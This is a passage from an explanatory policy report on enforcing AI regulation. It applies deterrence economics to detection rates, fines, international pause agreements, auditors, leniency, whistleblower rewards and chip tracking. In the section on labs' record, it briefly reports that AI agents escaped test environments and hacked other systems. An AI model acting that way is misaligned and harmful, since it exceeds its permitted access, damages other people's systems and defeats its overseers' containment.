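That last example also assumes that all million people gain the same amount from violating. Durlauf and Nagin let people differ, so the crime rate is the share of the population for whom violating is worth more than complying. A $50,000 fine would deter the hobbyist who gains $50, but at the same detection probability, a fraudster who expects to make $5,000 from the same model would need a fine of $5 million. A weak rule therefore tends to deter mainly the people with the least to gain, who may also be the least dangerous.

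### Why a larger fine cannot simply replace detection

In the formulas, a fine ten times as large makes up for a chance of detection one-tenth as large. Inspectors cost money, but raising the fine in a statute costs almost nothing. Becker finds that if offenders respond only to the average penalty, a government should catch almost none of them and punish those it catches extremely harshly. The case is stronger still if offenders dislike risk. Becker suggests that similar reasoning may explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined severe punishments with a low chance of capture.

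Suppose the chip trader owns nothing except the goods and $2 million in cash. Even if the legal fine is $20 million, the trader can lose only $12 million, including the goods, so p* rises from 14 to 29 percent. Raising the fine to $200 million wouldn't lower p*, because the trader couldn't pay it. Seizing the goods helps in this example, but seizure isn't always worthwhile. *Asset Forfeiture Laws and Criminal Deterrence*, by Johnson and Miceli, finds that when an offender's wealth limits the fine, seizing assets used in a crime may or may not be worthwhile, because seizures also impose costs on the capital market.

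Attitudes to risk change the answer too. The general formula is

p* = (U_success − U_comply) / (U_success − U_caught)

where U is the utility of each outcome, or how much it is worth to the person. Take a trader who has $40 million, and so ends up with $45 million after a successful shipment and $10 million after a failed one. If each doubling of wealth is worth the same to this trader, which is a common way to model dislike of risk, p* is 8 percent. A trader who enjoys risk, and whose utility rises with the square of wealth, has a p* of 22 percent. The regulator does not know which kind of trader it faces, so "14 percent" really means something like 8 to 22 percent, even when the dollar amounts are exact.

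Risk-averse people are easier to deter with rare, heavy fines, but those fines also expose everyone who still violates the rule to a small chance of ruin. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics' *law, public enforcement of* (2008) counts the burden of bearing this risk as a harm to society that could outweigh the money saved on enforcement. This objection is stronger for a rule that ordinary people break, such as a limit on downloads, than for one aimed at a few large companies.

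Judges and juries may also refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe, as Becker recognised, in which case raising the penalty would lower the chance of punishment. English law once threatened death for many lesser crimes, but courts seldom carried out the sentence. A judge would probably not fine a student $50,000 for $50 worth of enjoyment, and courts would be even less likely to impose such fines a thousand times a year.

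Jeremy Bentham held that the less certain a punishment is, the more severe it should be. Becker accepts this rule when the chance of punishment is fixed, but argues that a government that can choose both the chance and the severity will often want to raise them together as an offence becomes more harmful. His figures for American felonies in 1960 fit that pattern, with more serious crimes generally having higher conviction rates and longer sentences.

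The formulas also depend on what the violator believes. If inspectors find 20 percent of illegal shipments but the trader thinks they find 5 percent, the trader will ship, although the true figure is well above the break-even 14 percent. Making the shipment unattractive at a believed risk of 5 percent would take a loss of $95 million instead of $30 million. No fine will deter a trader who believes that the chance is zero. (The opposite mistake helps the regulator for as long as it lasts.)

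Durlauf and Nagin start from Becker's model but recommend nearly the opposite of its harshest conclusion, tentatively suggesting that money be moved from prisons to police. A more modest conclusion for AI rules is that a fine can make up for a low chance of detection only if the violator can pay it, the court will impose it, and the violator knows there is some chance of being caught and fined.

### When inspectors make mistakes

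The calculation so far assumes that traders who comply are never punished. If inspectors sometimes punish innocent traders, complying also carries a risk, and the threat of punishment deters less. Suppose an honest trader has a 5 percent chance of wrongly losing the same $30 million. Honest trading now costs $1.5 million on average, and p* for the illegal shipment rises from 14 to 19 percent. Deterrence depends on the difference between the guilty trader's risk of punishment and the innocent trader's, so an agency that finds more violations by accusing nearly everyone gains very little.

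This problem is especially awkward for rules about how an AI model behaves, because a regulator usually tests a limited number of outputs and a model that breaks the rule may pass by luck. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues propose making the provider bear that uncertainty in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026). A provider pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence whose value depends on the test results. The regulator sets the terms so that every provider who follows the rule can expect a profit and no provider who breaks it can expect to earn back the fee.

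In an invented example, the fee is $1 million and a licence for a model that passes is worth $10 million. A provider whose model has an 8 percent chance of passing expects to earn $800,000, which is less than the fee, so it stays away. A provider with a 95 percent chance expects $9.5 million and enters. The break-even point is a 10 percent chance of passing, so the test has to fail at least 90 percent of the bad models. If the fee were $5 million, failing half of them would be enough, and the good provider would still enter. Charging a large fee in advance also avoids relying on fines that violators may be unable to pay, though it would keep out some honest small firms that cannot afford the fee.

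Singh and colleagues prove that terms like these exist only for rules where any random mixture of results that break the rule also counts as breaking it. A checklist that a provider fails by missing any single item usually does not meet this condition, even when each item would be enforceable alone. Their scheme assumes that providers are rational and calculate their chances, and it does not physically stop anyone from releasing a model.

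### One violation or twenty

A trader who makes twenty shipments, each with a 5 percent chance of detection, has a 36 percent chance (0.95^20) of escaping every time and a 64 percent chance of being caught at least once. This does not show that the rule deters the trader, even though 64 percent is above the trader's break-even point of 14 percent.

But twenty shipments also bring in twenty profits. If the penalty covers only the shipment that inspectors find, each shipment is worth an average of 0.95 × $5 million − 0.05 × $30 million, or $3.25 million, and the trader has as much reason to make the twentieth as the first. Repetition makes it likely that the authorities will eventually catch the trader, but this deters the trader only if getting caught once costs more than the penalty for that one shipment.

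Suppose the authorities can also take back the profits from all earlier shipments. After 13 successful shipments, the trader has $65 million of past profit at risk in addition to the usual $30 million. The next shipment has a 95 percent chance of gaining $5 million and a 5 percent chance of losing $95 million. The expected gain and expected loss are both $4.75 million, so the trader has no reason to continue. But the first shipment is still attractive, and inspectors have only a 49 percent chance of detecting any of the first 13.

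The risk of losing a lawful business is a stronger deterrent. If the trader also owns a legal business worth $100 million that would not survive the scandal, p* for a single shipment is 5/135, or just under 4 percent, so inspectors who find 5 percent of shipments deter even the first one. An inspection rate that deters an established distributor can therefore be nearly useless against a company created last month.

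The 64 percent figure also assumes that each shipment has an independent chance of being caught. If inspectors watch one port closely and never visit another, a trader who uses the second port can make a hundred shipments as safely as one. In the extreme case, where inspectors always catch the same 5 percent of traders and never catch the rest, the chance of detection stays at 5 percent however often a trader ships. Random inspections are valuable partly because they make the chance of detection rise with each additional shipment.

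A single secret training run doesn't give inspectors the extra chances at detection that repeated violations would, but it does take time. If inspectors have a 5 percent chance of finding the run each month, they have a 26 percent chance of finding a six-month run before it ends. The calculation therefore needs both the monthly detection rate and the number of months before discovery comes too late.

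### A pause between rival states

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to an agreement between two countries to pause frontier AI development. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leader and a follower that is six months behind. Both countries pay for monitoring, and then each decides whether to honour the pause or secretly continue development. No court can fine a government, so the only sanction for cheating is that the other country resumes its own development if it finds out.

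Each country receives one of four payoffs. Each payoff is a score for how well things turn out, based on the chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe, the value of strategic control and the cost of development.

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It secretly advances and the rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both countries honour the pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the rival advances | 0.6 |

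Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race and receive 1.0 when they could have had 2.5. With monitoring, a country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds and falls back to 1.0 if the rival finds out in time. Cheating and complying are worth the same when

(1 − p) × 3.2 + p × 1.0 = 2.5

which gives p* = 0.7/2.2, or 32 percent. This is the forfeiture formula again. The country gains 0.7 by cheating successfully, and if it fails it loses that gain and another 1.5.

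Gan points out that deterrence does not require near-certain detection. But with a 32 percent chance of detection, a country that did try to break out would succeed 68 percent of the time. Neither government will try if both calculate correctly and hold the assumed values, but a breakout becomes a serious risk if one misjudges the odds or values control more highly than its rival supposed.

The threat to respond also has to be believable. A country that discovers cheating can keep waiting, for a payoff of 0.6, or resume development, for a payoff of 1.0. In this example it resumes, but only because the strategic control it recovers is worth more than the added cost and risk of a race.

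Monitoring has to detect cheating within what Gan calls the response window, the time before the follower catches up. The follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Its progress would slow because about 81 percent of it initially comes from absorbing the leader's ideas, and fewer of these remain as the gap closes. A 32 percent chance of detection over 12 months requires monitoring that produces an average of 0.032 findings per month. At that rate, the average wait for a finding would be about 31 months, so monitoring can deter cheating even though it would usually detect the cheating too late.

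During the pause, both countries keep installing chips, and Gan assumes compute doubles every six months. The gap in ability stays the same, but a country that starts to cheat later has more computing power and closes the gap sooner. The window shrinks to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. If the countries kept the original level of monitoring, the chance of finding a violation in time would fall from 32 percent to about 17 percent by the end of the second year.

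The two countries could pay for more monitoring. Each gains 1.5 from the agreement compared with a race, so neither will spend more than that on checking it. Under Gan's assumptions, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs about 0.9 at the start and 1.8 after two years. The cost reaches 1.5 in month 18.9, when the window is 6.9 months long. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for it.

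That date depends heavily on the assumptions. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement workable until month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If a country needs two months to resume development after a discovery, the date moves to month 10.9. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would work at the original monitoring cost. A verified promise by both countries to do the same amount of safety research would extend the date to month 25.5, because it makes honouring the pause more valuable.

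Gan describes the numbers as illustrative and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, which determine the payoffs. Changing the numbers changes the basic result. If an unanswered breakout were worth 4.0 instead of 3.2, p* would be 50 percent. If the leader got 55 percent of the control after a race instead of half, the last workable date would move from month 18.9 to month 10.8, because the follower would have less to gain from the agreement.

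A more dangerous race can make a pause harder to enforce, even though it makes the pause more valuable. Elsewhere in the paper, Gan simulates a world in which a race would have an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. At first, a leader that discovers cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to race isn't believable and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. Safety research gradually makes the threat believable, and the agreement works only from about month 6 to month 10.

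The cheater may also win less than the model assumes. The model treats overtaking the paused leader as a decisive victory, but in Gan's simulation, a leader that waits out a full 36-month pause still reaches the most advanced stage first because it is much faster once it resumes. The 32 percent figure therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. Gan also assumes that findings are public and always true, while real governments would dispute them.

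The exact month is therefore not very reliable. The finding that a fixed inspection programme becomes less adequate as compute grows is more robust, because the window shrinks in nearly every version Gan tries. For a five-year pause, such as the one in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, negotiators would need a detection standard that gets stricter over time or a limit on compute growth.

### When deterrence is not enough

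The break-even probability is the chance of detection needed to deter a violation. To keep attempted violations from succeeding, an authority needs a prevention target, the chance that it will find and stop an attempt before the harm occurs. In Gan's model, cutting a breakout's chance of success from 68 to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring as deterrence does, or about three and a half times what the countries would pay for. The most they would pay at the start buys a 49 percent chance of detection, so about half of all attempts would still succeed.

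A simple formula helps to set the target. If a is the chance that somebody attempts the violation despite the rule, and t is the largest chance of success that the authority will accept, then the chance of stopping an attempt has to be at least

1 − t / a

Suppose the authority will accept a 1 percent chance of a successful violation over some period. If there is a 10 percent chance that somebody tries, the authority has to stop 90 percent of attempts. If deterrence has reduced the chance of an attempt to 2 percent, stopping half of attempts is enough. But if eight labs each have a 2 percent chance of trying, the authority needs to stop about 94 percent of attempts to keep the overall risk at 1 percent.

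Nobody can measure a with any precision when violations are rare. But the formula shows that an authority relying on deterrence alone is assuming a is already below t. That may be reasonable for a handful of companies that calculate carefully and have a lot to lose, but it is a poor assumption about millions of people, a few of whom may want to cause harm and won't care about the penalty.

For most violations, the deterrence threshold is still the right place to start. Each illegal chip shipment that gets through does limited damage, so it makes little sense to pay to stop 95 percent of shipments if finding 20 percent would persuade most traders to quit. The reason to set a separate prevention target is that some violations could cause irreversible harm.

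Deterrence and prevention differ most in when the regulator must discover a violation. A fine can deter a lab even if the regulator discovers the violation a year later, but prevention requires discovery before the harm. When a lab publishes forbidden weights under its own name, the chance of detection is close to 100 percent, which is above the threshold for deterring any lab that has more to lose than to gain. But the chance of detecting the release before anyone downloads a copy may be close to zero.

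## Finding violations inside AI labs

A regulator can tell without inspectors that a lab has released a model or failed to publish a required safety plan, but other violations are hidden. A lab might fail to report a dangerous incident, let its staff use a risky model before anyone has assessed it, make false statements about its safety work, or train an undeclared model. Recent state laws cover several of these. Illinois passed one in July 2026 that will require large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and send the state their assessments of the risks from internal use, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The law also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risks. California and New York have similar rules.

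The evidence of these violations is mostly inside the lab. A large undeclared training run uses enough chips and electricity that an outsider might notice it, but a false incident report may leave only a few messages and the memories of half a dozen employees. Forbidden research can also require very little computing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of two well-known language models, which found that this was true of about half of the new techniques in them. Scher knows of no method that could reliably detect computing on that scale from outside.

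### How often authorities find corporate offences

The closest available evidence comes from fraud and price-fixing, which also take place inside companies with good lawyers and a lot to lose. Undetected offences are hard to count, so researchers have tried several ways to estimate their number.

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how much fraud ordinary scrutiny misses. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large US public companies, including Enron. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to examine the accounts closely. Journalists and investors betting on falling share prices were also looking for similar frauds. The paper compares how often frauds that had begun before this attention came to light at former Andersen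 clients and at other companies. For example, if the two groups were equally dishonest, but frauds came to light at 3 percent of the former clients and 1 percent of the other companies, ordinary scrutiny would have been finding at most a third of the frauds.

The actual estimate is also about a third, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 45 percent. It is an upper limit, because even the extra scrutiny must have missed some frauds. Other definitions of misconduct gave figures from 29 to 52 percent. The method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other auditors' clients. Earlier accounting studies support this, since they found no difference in rigour between Andersen and its competitors, although the assumption may sound doubtful given Andersen's collapse. If its clients were worse, the calculation understates how often fraud is normally detected. The frauds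 are only alleged, because the companies settled out of court.

Researchers have estimated yearly detection rates for cartels, which are groups of companies that secretly agree on prices or divide up markets. Bryant and Eckard (1991) based their estimate on how long discovered cartels had lasted. If a cartel has the same chance of ending every year, its average lifetime in years is one divided by that chance, so an average of 6.7 years implies a chance of 15 percent. Using 184 US convictions from 1961 to 1988, they estimated 13 to 17 percent. Combe, Monnier and Legal (2008), in *Cartels*, applied the same method to cartels that the European Commission had convicted since 1969 and got 12.9 to 13.3 percent.

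People often cite these studies as showing that a cartel has about a 15 percent chance of getting caught each year. That is a mistake, as Harrington and Wei explain in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*. The method estimates the chance that a cartel ends for any reason, and many cartels collapse without any help from the authorities. If 10 percent collapse by themselves each year, a 15 percent chance of ending leaves a chance of only 5.6 percent that the authorities catch one that is still running. (Harrington had made the same mistake in an earlier paper.)

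*A tip of the iceberg?* (Ormosi, 2011) estimates how likely the European Commission was to detect cartels, using a method from ecologists, who estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch, releasing them and seeing how many turn up again. Some companies join one cartel after another, so if the Commission caught a company in 1990 and again in 1994, the method counts the years between as missed chances to catch it. Using records of 492 companies, 94 of them repeat offenders, Ormosi estimated that the yearly chance of detection between 1985 and 2005 was below 20 percent in all but three years and often below 10 percent. A company that behaved honestly for a few years between cartels looks the same in this data as one that got away with it, which would make the Commission seem less effective than it was. But the method also leaves out companies that the Commission never caught,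 and their chance of detection was presumably lower.

| Study | Offences | Estimate | What the number means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck and colleagues | Fraud at large US companies | About 33 percent | Upper limit on the share found in normal times |
| Bryant and Eckard | US cartels, 1961–88 | 13 to 17 percent a year | Chance that a cartel ends for any reason |
| Combe and colleagues | EU cartels, 1969–2007 | 12.9 to 13.3 percent a year | Chance that a cartel ends for any reason |
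| Ormosi | Companies in EU cartels, 1985–2005 | Under 20 percent in most years | Chance of detection for companies caught at least once |

Detection rates like these would not deter many labs. The lab that stood to gain $500 million from an early release had a break-even detection probability of 83 percent if it kept the gain and risked only a fine, far above one in three. A one-in-three chance would be enough to deter it if it also risked losing $1.4 billion in contracts, which lowered its break-even point to 25 percent. Even if the chance of detection really were 15 percent a year, a six-month violation would have only about an 8 percent chance of being detected before it ended.

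Agencies that pursue fraud and cartels have decades of experience, so a new AI regulator should not expect to outperform them through effort alone. Its main advantage is having few companies to watch. It could afford a full-time inspector at each of the five to ten American frontier developers, which no securities regulator could do for every public company in the United States.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined all the reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, journalists and industry-specific regulators played a large part in detecting them, and detection did not depend mainly on investors, auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). People were significantly more likely to expose a fraud if they had access to inside information or could earn money by reporting it. Hope of a better reputation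 seemed to motivate hardly anyone except journalists working on big cases.

### Inspections and resident evaluators

Most of the good evidence on inspecting companies comes from pollution control. *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement* (Gray and Shimshack, 2011), a review of mainly US research, found that inspections and penalties reduced later violations at both the targeted facility and others. Emissions also fell, so companies were changing more than their paperwork.

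Current AI laws rely heavily on disclosure, which has a weaker record than inspections and fines. Shimshack (2019), in *Written Testimony prepared for the House Committee on Energy and Commerce*, said that disclosure rules and voluntary programmes can be effective when they add to inspections and fines but not when they replace them. There is much less research on disclosure and voluntary programmes, and its results are mixed.

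More inspections do not always improve compliance much. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which an environmental regulator in India doubled the rate of inspections at a group of industrial plants, with the extra visits assigned at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator had already been concentrating on the plants it suspected, so half of all plants received less than one visit a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the ones the regulator chose. In the paper's simulations, inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though its information about pollution was poor.

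An AI regulator could visit every frontier lab, but it would have to choose which projects, models and records to inspect at each one. Good reasons to inspect a project would include a tip from an employee or a model with abilities that its declared training cannot explain. The Indian result suggests spending most of the inspectors' time on leads like these. Some random checks are still worthwhile, because without them a lab that gave inspectors no reason for suspicion could break the rules with almost no risk of being caught.

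Scher suggests placing full-time auditors inside the organizations most likely to carry out forbidden research. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a similar program since 1978, with resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant. Scher was writing about an international halt to AI research, but a national regulator could also use resident auditors to enforce ordinary safety laws.

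How much a resident evaluator can see depends on the access the law provides. With a desk at the lab and permission to read its internal systems, the evaluator could compare the training runs on the lab's computers with the runs it has declared. They could also see which unreleased models the staff use every day, and read about incidents as employees record them, well before the deadline for reporting them to the state. If they had watched the safety tests, they would know whether the lab's published description of them was true. An annual visitor would have to reconstruct all this from documents. But even a resident sees only the work on systems they know about, so residency can't rule out a separate secret project.

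Scher lists other candidate tools for evaluators. Labs could register research plans in advance, and AI systems could screen code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. A lab could also have five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no forbidden work is taking place. A false statement would then require every signer to lie or be misinformed, and each has a personal reason to ask questions before signing. Scher warns that some of these tools are not ready to use.

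### Who pays the auditor

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. It is the first US state to do so. The audit report has to describe how the auditor handles conflicts of interest, but the lab chooses the auditor, which is itself the most obvious conflict.

The Indian state of Gujarat had used a similar system for its most polluting factories since 1996. Each factory hired and paid an auditor, who measured its pollution and reported to the state. As sensible precautions, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Even so, audits often sold for less than the measurements cost to take, which suggests that some auditors were not taking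 them.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different system on 473 plants. Half of the plants, chosen at random, had to use a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid these auditors a flat fee high enough to cover the work. Independent engineers repeated 20 percent of the measurements on unannounced visits, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings.

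Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system reduced these false reports by 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that did not pay them. This is strong evidence that the false reports came from the auditors' incentives rather than their character. Plants also cut their pollution under the new system. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, since they had the most to lose from an honest report when the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

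The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and repeated measurements together, so it cannot show which mattered most. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped by itself. A state that copied only one part might get much less benefit.

To apply the whole package to AI, a state could charge each lab a fee, assign the auditor, pay the auditor a fixed rate, and have a second team repeat a fifth of the checks. The repeat checks would be the hardest step because compliance is harder to compare than measurements from the same pipe. Two honest auditors could disagree about whether a lab has "substantially complied" with a framework it wrote for itself. The second team should therefore concentrate on questions with definite answers, such as whether the lab ran a promised test before releasing a model, what the result was, and whether the lab reported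 as many serious incidents to the state as its internal records show.

Random assignment also works less well in a small market. If only three firms have the skills to audit a frontier lab, each lab will keep getting the same three, and each firm will know that the lab might later hire it for other work. A state could forbid auditors from selling other services to the labs they audit, though this might shrink the pool of auditors further. Labs would probably also object to showing their most valuable secrets to an auditor they had not chosen. That concern is reasonable, but confidentiality rules and secure rooms can address much of it without letting labs choose their auditors.

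### Rewards for confessing

Competition authorities often offer leniency to the first cartel member that confesses, while the others face the full penalty. The offer works by making each member afraid that another will confess first. Suppose two executives have hidden an offence, and there is a 10 percent chance that the authorities will find out and each will lose $2 million. Staying silent costs each of them $200,000 on average. If the first to confess will go free, and each executive thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the other will do it, the average cost of staying silent rises to $740,000, even though the authorities are no better at investigating.

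Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, looked for this effect in 20 years of US cartel cases, which included a major expansion of the leniency programme in 1993. If leniency helps the authorities find cartels, discoveries should jump soon after the change. If it also deters companies from forming cartels, discoveries should later fall below their original level because fewer cartels exist. Miller's results were consistent with both effects. Brenner found no evidence that a European programme introduced in 1996 had made collusion harder, but the data ended in 2003, soon after the Commission revised the programme.

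Leniency may also depend on ordinary investigations, since an agency that never investigated anything would probably receive few confessions. Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall estimate that 80 to 90 percent of US leniency applications arrived after the Justice Department had already opened an investigation. In the example, if an investigation raises the chance of discovery from 10 to 60 percent, the average cost of silence rises from $740,000 to $1.44 million, which makes confessing much more attractive.

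Leniency for companies can help expose a cartel because its members can report one another. A violation inside a lab usually involves only one company, so the same offer would do little unless a cloud provider or another partner had taken part. Leniency for individuals is more promising. A law could promise immunity to the first employee who reports a hidden violation, even if that employee helped carry it out. Immunity would mean little to employees who faced no personal penalty, so this only works if the law holds individuals responsible as well as the company.

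A lab can also report itself. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 how a regulator can encourage this without weakening deterrence much. Suppose a lab has hidden a violation and has a 20 percent chance of paying a $30 million penalty for it. Its expected penalty is $6 million. If the penalty for a lab that comes forward is slightly less than that, the lab does better by reporting. Breaking the rule still costs nearly as much as before, and the regulator doesn't have to spend money investigating a lab that has confessed.

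The discount for self-reporting has to match the real chance of detection. If that chance is 2 percent, a lab that stays silent expects to pay only $600,000, so the regulator has to offer a smaller penalty than that. The regulator loses nothing by charging so little, because the lab never expected to pay more, but self-reporting can achieve little when nobody is looking for violations.

Bad publicity can stop a lab from reporting its own violation. Suppose that the lab would lose another $10 million in business if the public heard about the violation. Staying silent then costs the lab $8 million on average, because it has a 20 percent chance of losing $40 million. A public confession costs at least $10 million even if the regulator charges nothing, so the lab keeps quiet. If the regulator keeps the report confidential, any penalty below $8 million makes reporting worthwhile. The drawback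 is that customers learn less about the lab's safety, but confidentiality may still be justified when the regulator needs to hear about an incident quickly enough to stop the next one.

### What an employee would need in order to report

The SEC runs the best-known reward programme for corporate whistleblowers. It pays people 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects when their original information leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), it awarded more than $60 million to 48 people that year.

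It also received about 27,000 tips, roughly 12,000 of them from two individuals. It made about one award for every 300 of the remaining tips, although most awards probably concerned tips from earlier years. An insider with documents has much better odds than the average tipster, but a regulator that sets up a reward programme needs enough staff to find the useful tips.

The size of the awards is also unpredictable. *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026), an article for a news site that favours whistleblowers, reports that the SEC awarded $600 million in fiscal year 2023, $255 million in 2024 and $60 million in 2025. The total for 2026 had reached $88 million by August, but nearly 90 percent of it went to three people. Stephen Kohn, who chairs the National Whistleblower Center, calls the small awards self-defeating because large ones are what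 bring senior executives forward. The yearly totals don't show whether the SEC has become less generous, since each award is a share of the money the SEC collects, which varies.

State AI laws protect employees in other ways. The Illinois law forbids retaliation against covered employees who report catastrophic risks or violations. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates on the status of a report. California lets covered employees sue over retaliation. These protections matter, but they don't address the fact that many AI lab employees own part of the company.

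An employee with $4 million of shares, half of which they will receive only if they stay, might expect that reporting a serious violation would reduce the company's value by 10 percent and cost them $400,000. They might also see a 20 percent chance of losing their job and the $2 million of shares they haven't yet received, an average loss of another $400,000. If they also think other labs would be reluctant to hire them, and value that harm at $500,000, reporting would cost them $1.3 million on average. A perfectly enforced ban on retaliation would remove the risk to their job and perhaps some of the harm to their career, but they would still lose $400,000 from the fall in the share price.

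A reward under the SEC's rules would not make up the difference for a first violation of the Illinois law. If the employee thinks a report has a one-in-four chance of leading to an award, the award has to be $5.2 million to cover the average loss. At the SEC's maximum rate of 30 percent, the state would have to collect more than $17 million from the lab. The Illinois law sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation. Thirty percent of that is $300,000, but the employee would receive nothing because the SEC's rules require sanctions of more than $1 million.

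A state that wanted to reward AI whistleblowers would therefore have to raise fines greatly or set rewards independently of them. It could offer a fixed sum for information that exposes a serious hidden violation, or replace the shares an employee loses by reporting. These payments would be large next to public salaries, but small compared with the cost of an inspection system that could find the same information without whistleblowers.

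Some employees would report a dangerous violation for reasons other than money, even at great personal sacrifice. But a regulator that depends on them is asking a few people to make that sacrifice for everyone else's safety. Employees also need a secure way to contact somebody outside the company and a clear legal right to hand over confidential documents. Anonymity offers less protection when only six people knew about the violation, because the company can more easily work out who reported it.

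Rewards based on the size of a penalty can tempt people to wait while a violation grows. In fiscal year 2025, the SEC reduced eight awards for unreasonable delay and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. An AI whistleblower programme could go further and pay the most for reports that arrive before a model is released, when the regulator can still prevent the harm.

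### Using the tools together

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 58 studies of efforts to deter corporate crime, grouped into laws, punishments, regulatory policies such as inspections, and combinations of measures. Of the measures used alone, only regulatory policies significantly deterred companies, and that result was not consistent across types of study. Combinations consistently deterred both companies and individuals. The researchers recommend regular inspections with some education or cooperation. They also note that the studies define corporate crime in different ways, so the review is better evidence for combining measures than for any particular combination.

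If an employee has a 15 percent chance of exposing a violation, an auditor 15 percent and a resident evaluator 10 percent, the chance that at least one of them exposes it is 35 percent. That is enough to deter the lab with a break-even point of 25 percent, although none of the three would be enough alone. The calculation assumes that the three chances are independent. If the auditor and the evaluator rely on the same internal records, an error in those records could mislead both, and the real chance would be lower.

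The tools can make each other more effective. A tip gives inspectors a lead, which the random visits in India lacked, and the inspection that follows gives managers a reason to confess before somebody else does. It would be a mistake to judge a whistleblower programme only by the cases it starts, because an employee who explains where to look can also help inspectors complete an investigation that would otherwise fail.

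### The labs' record so far

A lab's compliance is easy to check when it is publicly visible, as it was when Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026. But under the first state laws, authorities depend largely on the labs' own reports to learn about serious incidents and the risks of internal models. The first audits that Illinois requires are more than a year away.

Counting reported incidents will not show how common violations are. Ormosi points out that a rise in discovered cartels can mean either that authorities are finding more of them or that companies are forming more. Likewise, a lab that reports ten incidents while its competitor reports none may be more dangerous or just more honest. An auditor could help distinguish these cases by comparing each lab's reports with its internal records.

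Labs that disclose problems may attract official attention that quieter competitors avoid. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the European Commission was planning formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. An investigation is not a finding that either company broke the law, and incidents this serious were hard for the Commission to ignore. But if it imposes penalties, it should penalize a lab that came forward promptly much less than one that hid the same incident, or other labs will have good reason to say nothing.

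## Restricting chips, data centres and large training runs

Hardware controls work best before training ends, because a large training run is much harder to hide than a finished model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips. Nvidia's H100, which researchers use as a standard unit of compute, draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them could draw up to 70 megawatts, excluding cooling. By contrast, Barnett notes that the weights of the best open models take up about one terabyte, and that a handful of chips can run a frontier model.

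Most of this hardware also belongs to a few companies. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, the main American cloud providers hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022. (An H100-equivalent is as much computing capacity as one H100 provides, whatever chips provide it.)

### Control points from the factory to the cloud

A chip passes through several control points before anyone trains a model on it, and an authority can learn something different at each.

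| Control point | What an authority can learn there | What it cannot learn there |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of chip-making machines | Which factories could produce advanced chips | How many chips they produce |
| Chip factories and memory suppliers | How many chips exist and how powerful they are | Who ends up with them |
| Chip designers and server makers | Who bought the chips first, and how many | Who bought them later |
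| Data centres | Whether the chips are where the records put them, and how much power they use | What the chips are computing, without further monitoring |
| Cloud companies | Who rents the chips, how many and for how long | Anything about chips outside the cloud |

Barnett thinks it is considerably easier to track new chips as they leave the factory than to find chips already sold. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that smuggling was hard for the company to control because it probably involved a "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*).

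Comparing records from two control points can reveal discrepancies that neither set would show alone. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) takes these figures from press investigations. The gap of about 50,000 chips was a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove where the chips went, and Epoch AI's model allows for none of them having reached China.

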